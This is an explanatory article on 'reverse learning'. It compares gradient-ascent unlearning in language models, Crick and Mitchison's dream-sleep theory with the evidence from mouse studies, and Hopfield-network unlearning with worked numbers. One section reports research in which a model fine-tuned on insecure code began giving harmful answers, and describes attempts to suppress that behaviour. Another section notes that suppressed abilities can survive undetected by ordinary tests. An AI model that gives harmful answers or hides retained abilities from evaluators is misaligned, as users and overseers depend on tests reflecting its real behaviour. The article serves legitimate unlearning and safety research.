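# Reverse learning and language models: can a model unlearn unwanted behaviour from its own samples?

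## Language models, unlearning and the difference between removal and suppression

Reverse learning means changing a network's connections in the direction opposite to learning, to make a particular pattern of activity less likely. Francis Crick and Graeme Mitchison proposed in *The function of dream sleep* (1983) that dreaming brains do this to their own unwanted activity. Some training methods for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are similar. These models sometimes produce abuse, endless repetition or invented facts, and anyone who runs one for long enough can collect examples. Can developers train a model out of producing such outputs by having it generate them and then reversing the learning step?

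To answer whether a model can unlearn unwanted behaviour from its own samples, we need to explain how language models generate text and learn, and define what counts as successful unlearning. The definition matters because a model can stop doing something without losing the ability to do it.

### How a language model writes

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

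p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, which is 1 in the plain case. The probabilities are all above zero, so no token is strictly impossible. Because they add up to one, a token can lose probability only if others gain it.

A language model calculates the probability of a text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the tokens before it. If the tokens of a three-token reply have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the reply has probability 0.01. The model therefore assigns some probability, usually tiny, to every possible text, including every insult and false statement. A behaviour such as abuse corresponds to a very large set of texts, and how often users see it depends on the total probability of those texts given the users' prompts.

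The program writes by drawing one token at random according to these probabilities, appending it to the text and repeating. This is called sampling, and it is why the same prompt can give different answers on different runs. The temperature, T, controls how strongly the draw favours high-scoring tokens. If three tokens have scores 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at T = 1. They become 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at T = 0.5, and 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the program picks the top-scoring token every time, so a test run at very low temperature can miss a behaviour that appears in one answer out of fifty at T = 1.

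### How it learns, and what reversing that means

The scores depend on the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that set the strengths of its internal connections. Training adjusts them to make given texts more probable. The usual measure of error, the prediction loss, is the sum over tokens of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

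L(θ) = − Σ_t log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

where θ stands for all the weights and x_t for the token at position t. A token to which the model gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. For each weight, the training program works out how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The full list of these slopes is the gradient. One training step moves every weight a little way against its slope:

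θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

with η, the learning rate, setting the size of the step. Pretraining repeats this over an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning is more of the same on a smaller and more carefully chosen set, starting from the pretrained weights.

Reversing the step changes one sign, so the weights move by +η ∇L(θ) and the text becomes less likely. This is gradient ascent, which *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) treats as the representative baseline among methods that work directly on the likelihood of texts. The text can come from any source, but the version closest to reverse learning uses a self-generated negative, which is an output that the model samples and a scorer (a person, a rule or another model) marks as unwanted. The training program then takes a step up the loss on that output.

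Gradient ascent does not exactly reverse the original learning, though. The gradient is calculated from the model's current weights, which many other texts have changed since it first learned to insult people, so a step uphill today does not retrace the old step downhill. Ordinary training cannot push the loss below zero, but ascent has no natural stopping point because the loss grows without limit as a probability shrinks towards zero.

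For that reason researchers rarely run ascent alone. They choose a forget set, the examples whose influence is to go, and a retain set, the examples on which the model should stay as it was. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, write the combined objective in a form that covers most methods of this kind:

J(θ) = λ_f L_f(θ) + λ_r L_r(θ) + γ Ω(θ, θ₀)

Training minimises J. For gradient ascent, L_f is minus the average loss on the forget set, so lowering L_f raises that loss. L_r is the ordinary loss on the retain set. The optional Ω penalises moving far from the starting weights θ₀, and the three coefficients set the relative weight of the terms. Choosing these coefficients is much of the practical difficulty, because a model can forget the forget set by forgetting everything.

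### Unlearning a document and unlearning a behaviour

The word "unlearning" comes from the problem of data deletion, in which someone asks a company to remove their records from a trained model. Retraining the model from scratch without those records would comply, but it is too expensive. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, define the classical goal in terms of the training data D and the forget set F. Unlearning succeeds if the treated model is indistinguishable from one trained on D without F, or differs from it by no more than a stated tolerance. Because training involves chance, the definition compares distributions of models rather than two single models. Under this definition, if the retrained model would still sometimes guess the right answer, the unlearned model should too.

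A behaviour has no such F, because nobody can list the documents from which a model learned abusiveness, and many of them probably taught it useful things as well. Someone must also decide where the behaviour ends. For example, Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that refuses to help with bomb-making should withhold only step-by-step instructions or also the chemistry behind them. That is a policy question, which retraining can't resolve. Yoon and colleagues would reserve "unlearning" for deletion, and they class gradient ascent as suppression of output likelihood.

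Researchers have nonetheless come to use "unlearning" more loosely. *Quark* (2022), an early method for controlling generated text, already applied the term to toxicity, repetition and unwanted sentiment. Qiu and colleagues count biases and capabilities among the possible targets, which researchers usually represent with a set of examples they write. The looser usage is convenient and will probably last, but the objection has substance. Without a retrained model to compare against, researchers can easily mistake the absence of a behaviour from a model's output for successful unlearning.

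Self-generated negatives also look attractive when no forget set is available. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and Khatua (2026) observe that most methods and benchmarks assume the examples to forget are known in advance. When they built forget sets by searching a corpus for the songs and books to be forgotten, the results varied widely between models and algorithms, and the suppression was not selective. Sampling examples from the model avoids this search, but the resulting set contains only what the model produced and the scorer caught.

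### Suppression and removal

A behaviour is suppressed when it becomes rare in ordinary use but the model keeps what it needs to produce it. It is removed when the model no longer has what it needs, and restoring the behaviour takes about as much training as teaching it to a model that never had it. Four kinds of observation can help show which has happened.

| What someone does | What suppression predicts | What removal predicts |
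|---|---|---|
| Uses the model normally | The behaviour is rare | The behaviour is about as rare as in a model that never had it |
| Tries unusual prompts, such as paraphrases, other languages or deliberate tricks | Some prompts may bring it back | Prompts work no better than on a model that never had it |
| Retrains the model briefly on examples of the behaviour (a relearning test) | It returns quickly | It returns about as slowly as a new model would learn it |
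| Inspects the weights and the internal activity they produce | The information behind the behaviour is still there | Nothing is there beyond what a model without the behaviour would show |

Ordinary use and retraining can give very different evidence about whether a model has lost a behaviour, as an experiment with a small bilingual model shows. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, pretrained a model of about 34 million weights on passages whose sentences switched at random between English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. French became less probable because English became more probable, not because the training penalised French directly. Well before 100 steps, the rate of French in the model's free samples at temperature 1 had collapsed, so a tester who read only its output would have concluded that the French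 was gone.

Luo and colleagues then resumed bilingual training and measured how quickly French returned. They compared the treated model with one that had only ever seen English and with one that started from random weights. After the short English-only phase, French came back immediately, so the model had kept nearly everything it needed. This head start shrank substantially only after much longer fine-tuning, in runs of up to 100,000 steps. The removal of French therefore passed the test of ordinary use early on but failed the relearning test. The remaining ability eventually weakened because the weights kept drifting slowly long after the model had stopped writing French.

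Cleverer prompts would not necessarily have exposed it. In a companion experiment, Luo and colleagues used an artificial grammar and left half of its rules out of the fine-tuning data. When they later prompted the model with text that used the omitted rules, its continuations still followed the retained rules almost everywhere, although internal measurements showed that the omitted rules were intact.

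Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, checked the tests on models already known to have kept the facts or never learned them. The facts were the birth cities of invented people. One model never saw the facts to be forgotten. Others learned them and then underwent unlearning with their lower layers frozen, which guarantees that the facts survive in those layers. Kaleem scored each test by how well it distinguished the two kinds of model, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Direct questions and paraphrases scored between 0.51 and 0.58. Relearning and probes (small classifiers used to predict the city from the model's internal activity) scored from 0.65 to nearly 1.

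The better tests then disagreed about real unlearning methods. After one widely used method, probes found no more trace of the facts than in the never-taught model, yet the treated model relearned them considerably faster than the never-taught model learned them. The experiments used small models and one-word facts, with 48 people to forget, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger systems. The results are still a good reason to include relearning in the definition of removal instead of relying on probes alone.

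Relearning speed can also mislead, because slow relearning can mean either that the ability is gone or that training has built a barrier that further training must first remove. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) reports something like the second case. He, Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on insecure computer code, which made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, and then treated it with several methods. When they trained the original model, which had never been fine-tuned this way, on 18,000 examples of the code, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 26.5%. The same training raised the rate of the model that had received their best treatment only from 1.0% to 1.7%. If the treatment had only removed the behaviour, the treated model should have responded like the original. It had instead acquired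 some resistance, which is welcome in practice but is different from removal.

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a level between removal and suppression, where the internal representation is weakened but not erased. It places most gradient-based methods at the lowest level, behavioural suppression. The bilingual model seems to have passed through the whole range, given enough steps.

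### An analogy to be tested

The link between the sleep theory and language models is an analogy. Crick and Mitchison wrote about the cortex, and the computer demonstration they could cite, by John Hopfield and colleagues, used a very simple memory network. *The function of dream sleep* left open how well reverse learning would work in more realistic networks. No paper appears to apply their theory by name to training language models out of bad behaviour. Behrouz, Hashemi and Mirrokni (2026) propose a "sleep" phase for language models, but to consolidate recent memories into long-term knowledge.

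He and colleagues ran something close to the literal procedure. They sampled answers from their corrupted model, kept the ones that a second model flagged as harmful, and applied gradient ascent to them, with a retain set to protect the rest of the model's behaviour. The share of harmful answers went from 29.5% to 32.1%, a change well within the spread between runs, and the average alignment score fell from 66 to 52 on a scale from 0 to 100. Gradient ascent on the insecure code that had caused the corruption reduced the share of harmful answers to 4.3%. The model's own harmful outputs were therefore the worse forget set here, and training against them did not even suppress the behaviour. However, they tested one configuration on one model and drew all the samples before treatment, whereas in Crick and Mitchison's proposal the network produces fresh activity as the changes accumulate.

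## Crick and Mitchison's theory of dream sleep

Crick shared a Nobel Prize for the structure of DNA and spent the later part of his career studying the brain. He and Mitchison, who worked at Cambridge, began by asking what stops memories from getting mixed up when one network of cells holds a great many of them. They suggested that the brain might deal with this problem during rapid eye movement (REM) sleep, when people have most of their vivid dreams.

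### Overloaded networks

Crick and Mitchison assumed that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, spreads each memory over many synapses (the connections between nerve cells), and that each synapse takes part in many memories. The death of a few cells therefore blurs many memories slightly but destroys none of them. Sharing synapses also makes memories interfere with each other. Suppose someone remembers a kitchen and a waiting room, both with a loud clock. The cells that respond to the clock have strong connections to the cells for both rooms, so the sound of a clock may call up a mixture of the two. Such mixtures become more common as the network stores more memories and as those memories overlap more.

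*The function of dream sleep* describes three ways in which an overloaded network is likely to misbehave. It may make far-fetched associations ("fantasy"), or keep settling into the same state or handful of states whatever signal it receives ("obsession"). A network that feeds back on itself may also respond to signals that would normally evoke nothing ("hallucination"). Crick and Mitchison took these terms from psychiatry but defined them in terms of networks, and they admitted that the underlying theory was tentative and idealised.

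Crick and Mitchison called the unwanted patterns parasitic modes and thought that the cortex could not avoid them. Genes could prevent them only by fixing the place and strength of every synapse in advance. They thought it more likely that growth lays down many of these details semi-randomly and experience then refines them, as is almost necessary for an animal that learns a lot of new information. Growth and learning would both create parasitic modes as a by-product, so the brain would need a way to clear them.

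### The remedy, and why it resembled REM sleep

To clean such a network, Crick and Mitchison would first shut off its main inputs and outputs. Internal sources then excite it repeatedly at random, perhaps with the balance tilted from inhibition towards excitation, so that any pattern on the verge of appearing does appear. After each burst, reverse learning very slightly weakens the synapses that normal learning would have strengthened to store the pattern. The effect builds up over hundreds of bursts.

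Much of this was already familiar to sleep researchers, as the following comparison shows.

| What the remedy requires | What Crick and Mitchison cite from REM sleep |
|---|---|
| A network cut off from the world | Many muscles, especially in the head and neck, relax more than in other sleep, and the brain loses its normal input and output channels |
| Random excitation from inside | The brain stem, at the base of the brain, stimulates the forebrain periodically and widely, and its own activity continues even in animals without a cortex |
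| Enough activity for parasitic modes to appear | Electrical recordings of the cortex resemble those of waking, and dreams are vivid and illogical |
| A weaker trace afterwards | People forget most dreams, and the few they recall fade quickly unless they rehearse them |
| More cleaning when many connections are new | Newborn humans may spend eight hours a day in REM sleep, and it is even more frequent before birth |

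Allan Hobson and Robert McCarley had already proposed that a generator in the brain stem produces dreams. Crick and Mitchison added the reverse learning step, which had the weakest evidence of any part of their case. A sleeper may forget a dream because the brain weakened its trace, as the theory requires, or because the brain never stored it. Thomas Kilduff, a sleep researcher quoted in SRI's *The brain may actively forget during dream sleep*, prefers the second explanation, which does not require reverse learning.

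The theory also lacked a known mechanism. In the usual account of learning, called Hebbian learning, a synapse grows stronger when the cells on both sides of it fire together. Reverse learning requires the synapse to weaken instead during REM sleep. Crick and Mitchison noted that certain brain-stem cells, which release chemicals such as noradrenaline, fall almost silent in REM sleep, so the chemistry of the cortex is different from when we are awake. This difference could allow a different learning rule, but it isn't evidence that one exists.

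### Random noise in place of a judge

Crick and Mitchison relied on the excitation itself to select which patterns to weaken. They supposed that a parasitic mode responds too readily to random noise, while a useful memory responds only to a specific and highly structured signal. If that is right, noise will mostly bring up the patterns that ought to go, and the brain can safely weaken whatever appears without judging whether it is false or harmful. This procedure therefore has no equivalent of the scorer that marks a language model's outputs as unwanted.

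Montague Ullman and Edward Storm criticised this idea in The Journal of Mind and Behavior's *Cognitive Psychology and Dream Research* (1986). They argued that "housekeeping" theories of dreaming depend on a notion of undesirable material that nobody can define in anatomical or physiological terms. Crick and Mitchison did define it physiologically, as patterns that noise excites too easily. But a useful memory that someone has relied on every day for years may also be easy to excite, and random excitation would activate both it and a parasitic mode without distinguishing between them.

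Kinouchi and Kinouchi based a revised theory on this weakness in *Dreams, endocannabinoids and itinerant dynamics in neural networks*. They describe memories as attractors, states that a network settles into from many starting points. A network that starts at random is most likely to settle into the attractor that the most starting points lead to, which may be a mixture of memories or one genuine memory that has grown too strong. They think the over-strong memories are the main target of reverse learning, because better learning rules can largely prevent mixtures, whereas fear, trauma and intensive practice will always leave some memories far stronger than the rest.

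This version fits the content of dreams better. Many dreams have a plot, some recur for years, and anxiety is the most common emotion in them, whereas dreams made of parasitic mixtures should be mostly incoherent. Kinouchi and Kinouchi treat nightmares after trauma as attempts to weaken a fear. They suggest that the mechanism involves the brain's own cannabis-like molecules. These can weaken synapses, and their receptors are dense in regions that are active during REM sleep. Some evidence on emotional memory does not fit easily with their view. *Sleep EEG oscillations and synaptic plasticity in memory consolidation* cites work by Wagner and colleagues in which sleep late in the night, when REM sleep is most common, favoured the retention of emotional memories over neutral ones. Matthew Walker tries to accommodate both ideas in his "sleep to forget and sleep to remember" hypothesis, in which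 the brain keeps the facts of an emotional event while reducing the emotion attached to them.

Kinouchi and Kinouchi also point out an advantage of reversing the sign. When reverse learning weakens an attractor, random excitation finds it less often, so the procedure moves on to other patterns without anyone directing it. With strengthening, each reactivation of a memory makes the next one more likely, until a single memory dominates the network. This comparison assumes that the excitation stays random. A brain that could choose which memories to reactivate, or limit how much each one grew, might strengthen memories in sleep without letting one dominate.

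Reverse learning is not completely self-limiting. Crick said in 1988 that if the process goes on too long, "one begins to wipe out everything".

### The later papers and their predictions

Crick and Mitchison returned to the theory in 1986 and 1995, in papers both titled "REM Sleep and Neural Nets". They kept the main proposal but put less emphasis on forgetting itself. Their slogan in 1983 was "We dream in order to forget." According to *From Complexity to Creativity* (1997), by the computer scientist Ben Goertzel, the 1986 version was "We dream to reduce fantasy and obsession." The new wording matches the simulations by Hopfield and colleagues, in which reverse learning suppressed most of the unwanted states and made the stored memories more equally accessible.

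The 1986 paper, in the same issue of The Journal of Mind and Behavior as Ullman and Storm's objection, put more weight on condensation, the way a dream can merge two people or places into one. Random stimulation should produce such mixtures from memories that share features, so the theory explains condensation without an extra assumption. This supports the theory only modestly, because any theory in which noise excites overlapping memories would predict the same thing, whatever happens to the synapses afterwards.

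The theory also makes a riskier prediction about brain size. If REM sleep lets a network hold more without confusion, an animal that lacks it should need a larger network. Crick and Mitchison pointed to the echidna, an egg-laying mammal, and two species of dolphin. All have relatively large brains, and researchers at the time had found no REM sleep in any of them.

Later recordings contradicted the first of these examples. Siegel reports in *REM sleep function* that the platypus and the echidna have far more REM sleep than any other group of warm-blooded animals. A defender of the theory can answer that the echidna's REM-like activity seems confined to the brain stem. If the bursts never excite the cortex, they cannot expose parasitic modes there, and the echidna may still need its large cortex. This answer saves the theory but makes the prediction much harder to test, because the amount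 of REM sleep in a species would no longer indicate how much unlearning its cortex does.

Dolphins and whales still fit the prediction, since Siegel finds no REM sleep in them and they have very large brains. But dolphins also sleep with one half of the brain at a time and have to surface to breathe, so they may lack REM sleep for reasons unrelated to memory. Birds are a less discussed problem for the prediction. They have the least REM sleep of any warm-blooded group, yet their brains are small, and some species remember thousands of places where they have hidden food.

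Siegel himself proposes that REM sleep helps regulate brain temperature. Across groups of warm-blooded animals, time in REM sleep falls as body temperature rises, with a correlation of −0.975. A p-value of 0.02 for such a strong correlation implies only about four data points, so this is thin support for a rival theory. It does show that one comparison between species can easily fit very different explanations.

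### Taking REM sleep away

The theory's most direct prediction is that an individual deprived of REM sleep should gradually show the symptoms of overload. Crick suggested in 1988 that a person with no REM sleep would mix things up, while a person with too much would be rather prosaic. Deprived animals make up for lost REM sleep on later nights, which Crick and Mitchison took as a sign that REM sleep has an important function. This rebound shows that the brain regulates REM sleep, but it is equally compatible with every other theory of what REM sleep is for.

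Experiments on REM sleep deprivation have given mixed results, partly because waking an animal each time it enters REM sleep also stresses it and breaks up the rest of its sleep. A 2001 review by Stickgold, Hobson and colleagues, *Sleep, Learning, and Dreams*, found good evidence that sleep helps to consolidate several kinds of learning, but less agreement about the effects of losing REM sleep. Certain antidepressants avoid some of the problems with waking animals. They suppress most REM sleep for as long as patients take them, and the patients do not develop an obvious excess of fantasy or obsession. Clomipramine, one of the strongest suppressors, is a standard treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder. These drugs change much else in the brain, and a clinical obsession is not the same as a network stuck in one state. Still, if the theory is right about adults, months with little REM sleep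 should produce some sign of overload.

Abundant REM sleep in the very young was one of the theory's better arguments, since a growing brain makes many partly random connections. Here too, the evidence now favours other explanations. *The Ponto-Geniculo-Occipital (PGO) Waves in Dreaming*, a review of the brain-stem bursts Crick and Mitchison had in mind, describes newborn rats whose REM sleep was drastically reduced for two weeks. As adults they had smaller brains and were hyperactive, anxious and slower to learn. Poor learning would fit the idea of a cluttered network, but smaller brains suggest that REM sleep supports growth. In a study covered by Washington State University's *REM sleep vital for young brains*, Marcos Frank and Michelle Dumoulin Bridi concluded that REM sleep makes experiences "stick" in the developing brain, which is nearly the opposite of reverse learning.

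### Evidence that sleep strengthens memories

The main rival to reverse learning is consolidation, the theory that the sleeping brain reactivates recent experiences to strengthen the memory of them. Cells active while a mouse learns a motor task become active again when it later sleeps. The review *Dendritic Spine Plasticity* describes an experiment in which disrupting this reactivation prevented both the learning and the growth of new synapses that normally accompanies it. However, the reactivation occurred in non-REM sleep, about which Crick and Mitchison made no claim, so the brain could consolidate memories in non-REM sleep and still use REM sleep for reverse learning.

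In *Causal evidence for the role of REM sleep theta rhythm*, Boyce, Glasgow and colleagues (2016) used optogenetics, which makes chosen cells respond to light, to silence mouse brain cells that sustain the theta rhythm, a regular wave of activity associated with memory. The mice still slept normally. When the researchers silenced the cells during REM sleep in a critical period after learning, the mice later failed to recognise that an object had moved, and they had poorer memory of a place where they had received a shock. Silencing the same cells outside REM sleep did not cause these impairments. At least some activity in REM sleep therefore preserves memories, and a theory that the brain weakens whatever is active during REM sleep needs to explain why.

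### Pruning new synapses

Two other lines of work in mice come closer to what Crick and Mitchison proposed. In *REM sleep selectively prunes and maintains new synapses in development and learning*, Wei Li and colleagues (2017) studied dendritic spines, the tiny outgrowths on which most excitatory synapses form. They compared what happened to new spines on one type of cell in the motor cortex with and without REM sleep, both in developing mice and in mice that had learned a new movement task. REM sleep removed some of the new spines, and this pruning helped later ones form during development and when the mice learned another task.

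This part of the result fits Crick and Mitchison's theory, in which later learning depends on forgetting. But REM sleep also strengthened and preserved other new spines, which the mice needed to improve at the task. Surges of calcium in the cell's branches were important for both the loss and the strengthening of spines. The 1983 proposal treats activity during REM sleep as a signal to weaken connections. In these mice, that activity led to weakening at some synapses and strengthening at others, so something besides activity must have determined which occurred. The experiment also did not establish that the lost spines had carried false associations rather than useful ones that the brain no longer needed.

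*REM sleep promotes experience-dependent dendritic spine elimination in the mouse cortex* extends the finding to other regions. In young mice, covering one eye increases the loss of spines in the visual cortex, and learning to fear a sound increases it in part of the frontal cortex. REM sleep promotes the loss in both cases. Because this pruning follows a particular experience, it again looks more like part of learning than a general clearance of noise.

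### Cells that promote forgetting

Izawa, Chowdhury and colleagues (2019), in *REM sleep-active MCH neurons are involved in forgetting hippocampus-dependent memories*, looked for forgetting directly. They studied cells in the hypothalamus that produce melanin-concentrating hormone (MCH). Many of these cells connect to the hippocampus, which is essential for new memories of places and events. The researchers gave mice two memory tests. In one, a mouse that remembers an object spends more time exploring an unfamiliar one. In the other, a mouse that remembers being shocked in a cage freezes when it returns there.

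Activating the MCH cells after learning made memory worse on both tests, and inhibiting them made it better. The researchers then recorded 146 individual cells. As Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The role of orexin and MCH neurons in the hypothalamus*, summarise the results, 52.8% were active in REM sleep, 34.9% in waking and 12.3% in both. To find out which activity mattered, Izawa and colleagues let mice become familiar with an object and then silenced the MCH cells only in REM sleep, only in non-REM sleep or only while the mice were awake. Memory improved only when the silencing took place in REM sleep. (The abstract has "impaired" at this point, apparently by mistake, since the results section of Nagoya University's news release of the same title (2019) describes an improvement.)

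This is good evidence that REM sleep can promote forgetting, and supporters of reverse learning can use it more readily than any other finding. But the details match the theory less well. Activating the ends of the MCH cells increased inhibition of the main cells of the hippocampus, so they fired less. In Crick and Mitchison's theory, the network must instead be excited enough for its faults to appear, and then altered according to which cells fired. The forgotten material was also a true memory of an object, stored in the hippocampus, whereas Crick and Mitchison proposed that false associations are removed from the cortex.

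Researchers disagree about the role of MCH cells. Carlos Blanco, Priyattam Shiromani and colleagues found that 70% of the MCH cells that were strongly active in REM sleep were also active when mice explored interesting objects, according to Sleep Review's *Brain cell activation during sleep*. This overlap is much larger than the one Izawa and colleagues reported, and Blanco's team suggested that the cells might help to form memories. Li, Zhu and colleagues cite another experiment in which inhibiting MCH cells while mice examined an object harmed their memory of it. Perhaps the cells help to record an event while it happens and help to erase the memory later, but the finding that they promote forgetting would not on its own have suggested the recording role.

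### Other theories of what sleep clears away

Giulio Tononi and Chiara Cirelli's synaptic homeostasis hypothesis addresses a similar problem of overload. Learning while awake strengthens synapses, and if this continued unchecked, they would reach their maximum strength and the brain could learn nothing more. The hypothesis is that sleep prevents this by reducing synaptic strength overall. Cirelli and Tononi (2020), in *Effects of sleep and waking on the synaptic ultrastructure*, describe how their laboratory reconstructed thousands of synapses from electron microscope images of mouse brains. The area of contact between cells, which tends to be larger at stronger synapses, was on average smaller after sleep than after waking. *Plasticity during Sleep Is Linked to Specific Regulation of Cortical Circuit Activity* gives the reduction as 18% in one of these studies, with the largest synapses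 spared.

Tononi and Cirelli have better physical evidence than Crick and Mitchison had, but for a different process. Homeostasis weakens synapses generally and lets the strongest stand out, so no pattern has to appear before the brain can weaken it. Reverse learning weakens particular patterns. It would also weaken the strongest memories most, because noise activates them most easily, whereas the largest synapses in the mice shrank least. Tononi and Cirelli's hypothesis also gives a central role to the slow waves of non-REM sleep. Smaller synapses after sleep are therefore not evidence for reverse learning, although both theories predict some weakening.

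In *The Overfitted Brain* (2021), the neuroscientist Erik Hoel applied a different idea from machine learning to dreams. A network that trains too long on a narrow set of examples may overfit, learning their accidental details and then doing badly on anything new. Engineers reduce the problem by corrupting the examples or adding noise during training. Hoel proposed that dreams do the same for animals, whose days are repetitive, and that dreams are strange because strange examples prevent overfitting. On this theory the brain benefits from learning from its dreams, whereas Crick and Mitchison proposed that it unlearns them. The direction of the synaptic change should in principle show which theory is right, but Hoel's case rests mostly on the analogy with artificial networks and on indirect evidence, such as people's tendency to dream about a repetitive game after playing it for hours.

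Some recent theorists propose that REM sleep serves both remembering and forgetting. *REM refines and rescues memory representations* takes this view and cites the results of Izawa and colleagues as evidence for the refining part. This is probably the most natural reading of the mouse experiments, and it keeps part of Crick and Mitchison's proposal.

### What would count as reverse learning

Crick and Mitchison were right that sleep involves forgetting as well as storage, and that REM sleep contributes to it, but the specific rule they proposed still has no direct support. To demonstrate it, researchers would need to record which cells fire together during REM sleep, measure the synapses between those cells before and after, and find that firing together had weakened them. They would also need to show that the weakened patterns were mostly false associations or over-strong memories, and that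 the animal remembered other things better as a result. None of the experiments above does this, and the strengthening that Wei Li and colleagues observed suggests that any such rule would apply to only some of the activity in REM sleep.

Crick and Mitchison repeated the simulations by Hopfield and colleagues and confirmed that reverse learning improved the network's memory. This result holds whether or not the brain uses reverse learning in REM sleep. Whether the method would help another kind of network depends on how that network stores what it has learned and on whether its faults are the patterns that random excitation tends to produce.

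## How unlearning works in a Hopfield network

A Hopfield network is simple enough that we can calculate what reverse learning does to each memory and each unwanted state. It has N units, each set to +1 or −1, and each pair is joined by a connection with the same strength in both directions. John Hopfield described it in 1982 as a model of memory. Physicists have studied it closely ever since, partly because it behaves like certain disordered magnetic materials.

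### Storage and recall

Write s_i for the state of unit i and J_ij for the connection between units i and j. A unit has no connection to itself, so J_ii = 0. To recall something, the network starts from a given state and updates its units one at a time. Each unit adds up its inputs from the others and takes the sign of the total:

s_i ← sign( Σ_j J_ij s_j )

When a full pass changes nothing, the network has reached a fixed point, the simplest kind of attractor. It always gets there, because every state has an energy that these updates can never raise:

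E(s) = − ½ Σ_{i≠j} J_ij s_i s_j

When a unit flips to match its total input, the energy falls by twice the size of that input. Since the network has a finite number of states, it must eventually reach a fixed point, a state where no single flip lowers the energy. Each fixed point is like the bottom of a valley in an energy landscape, and the starting states that lead to it form its basin of attraction.

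Hebbian storage puts the valleys where the memories are. If ξ_i^μ is the state of unit i in pattern μ, the rule for storing P patterns is

J_ij = (1/N) Σ_μ ξ_i^μ ξ_j^μ

Each pattern adds 1/N to the connection between two units if they have the same value in it and subtracts 1/N if they differ. A pattern is called a memory because the network, when started from a damaged copy of it, should settle into the original.

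To compare states we need the overlap, m_μ = (1/N) Σ_i ξ_i^μ s_i. It is 1 if the network is exactly in pattern μ and close to 0 if the two are unrelated. As Fachechi, Agliari and Barra (2018), in *Dreaming neural networks*, set out, the energy under Hebbian storage depends only on the overlaps, apart from a constant that is the same for every state:

E = − (N/2) Σ_μ m_μ²

A stored pattern has an overlap of 1 with itself and almost none with the others, so its energy is about −0.5N.

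The patterns interfere because they share connections. When the network is in a stored pattern, each unit receives an input of about 1 towards its correct state, plus contributions from all the other patterns. For random patterns, these contributions act like noise with a typical size of √(P/N), the square root of the load. At a load of 0.01, the noise is about 0.1 and almost never outweighs the correct input. At a load of 0.138, it is about 0.37, and roughly one unit in 280 receives a total input with the wrong sign. Each unit that flips disturbs the rest. *Learning About Learning* (2026), a teaching review, describes how above this load the errors can set off an avalanche that ruins the whole recall.

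### States that nobody stored

Even at low load, storing patterns creates extra valleys. *'Unlearning' has a stabilizing effect in collective memories* (Hopfield, Feinstein and Palmer, 1983) gives the example of a network that stores "Walter, white", "Walter, black" and "Harold, grey". The network may also settle into "Walter, grey" if grey resembles black and white equally. The two Walter memories agree on the name but cancel each other on the colour, so the Harold memory decides the colour. This is a spurious state, the model's closest equivalent to Crick and Mitchison's parasitic modes.

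The simplest spurious state for random patterns arises in the same way. Take three stored patterns and let each unit follow the majority:

s_i = sign( ξ_i¹ + ξ_i² + ξ_i³ )

This mixture differs from pattern 1 only where patterns 2 and 3 both disagree with pattern 1, which happens at a quarter of the units. Its overlap with pattern 1 is therefore 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. Its overlaps with patterns 2 and 3 are also 0.5, so its energy is −(N/2)(3 × 0.25) = −0.375N.

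That energy is higher than the −0.5N of a stored pattern, but the mixture is still a local minimum. Each unit's input has the same sign as its present state, with strength 1.5 where all three patterns agree and 0.5 where only two do, so no unit flips.

Larger odd numbers of patterns can also form mixtures. Fachechi and colleagues note that if the number of patterns grows in proportion to the number of units, the number of mixtures grows roughly exponentially. An overloaded network also has stable states that resemble none of the stored patterns.

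### The unlearning loop

Hopfield and colleagues started from a different problem. When they set the units at random and let the network settle, it reached some memories much more often than others. They called this the "50% of all stimuli remind me of sex" problem. Their remedy was a loop:

1. Set every unit to +1 or −1 at random.
2. Let the network settle into a fixed point s.
3. Change every connection by J_ij ← J_ij − (ε/N) s_i s_j, where ε is a small positive number.
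4. Start again from a new random state.

Step 3 is Hebbian storage with the sign reversed, so researchers call it an anti-Hebbian update. They often call each pass through the loop a dream. The loop does not refer to the stored patterns or check whether s is a memory or a mixture.

The main demonstration in the 1983 paper used five memories in 32 units, with ε = 0.01. Hopfield and colleagues left out the division by N in both storage and unlearning, so each dream still removed one hundredth of what storing a pattern had added. They measured each memory's accessibility, the fraction of random starting states that led to it. At first, the most accessible memory drew about three times as many starts as the least accessible. After about 200 dreams, the ratio had fallen to 1.4, and far fewer starts led to spurious states.

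They also tried two simpler changes, limiting the size of the connections and adding a threshold to the units. Neither improved memory as much as unlearning did. They thought this was because only unlearning adjusts the connections based on which states are easy to reach.

### One dream in numbers

Suppose a dream ends in state s, and another state has overlap q with s. Putting the anti-Hebbian update into the energy formula shows that the dream raises the other state's energy by (εN/2)q². The square makes the update fairly selective, since the energy of a state with half the overlap rises by only a quarter as much.

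If a dream ends in the three-pattern mixture, the mixture rises by εN/2 and each of its three patterns by εN/8. With ε = 0.01, that is 0.005N and 0.00125N. For a network of 1,000 units at low load, the energies are:

| State | Overlap with the mixture | Energy before | Rise | Energy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mixture | 1 | −375 | 5 | −370 |
| Each of its three patterns | 0.5 | −500 | 1.25 | −498.75 |
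| An unrelated stored pattern | about 0 | −500 | about 0 | −500 |

Each dream that ends in the mixture subtracts 0.01 from the input of 0.5 that holds the mixture's two-to-one units in place. After about 50 such dreams, that input reaches zero and the mixture is no longer stable, but every unit in the three stored patterns still has an input of at least 0.75 in the correct direction.

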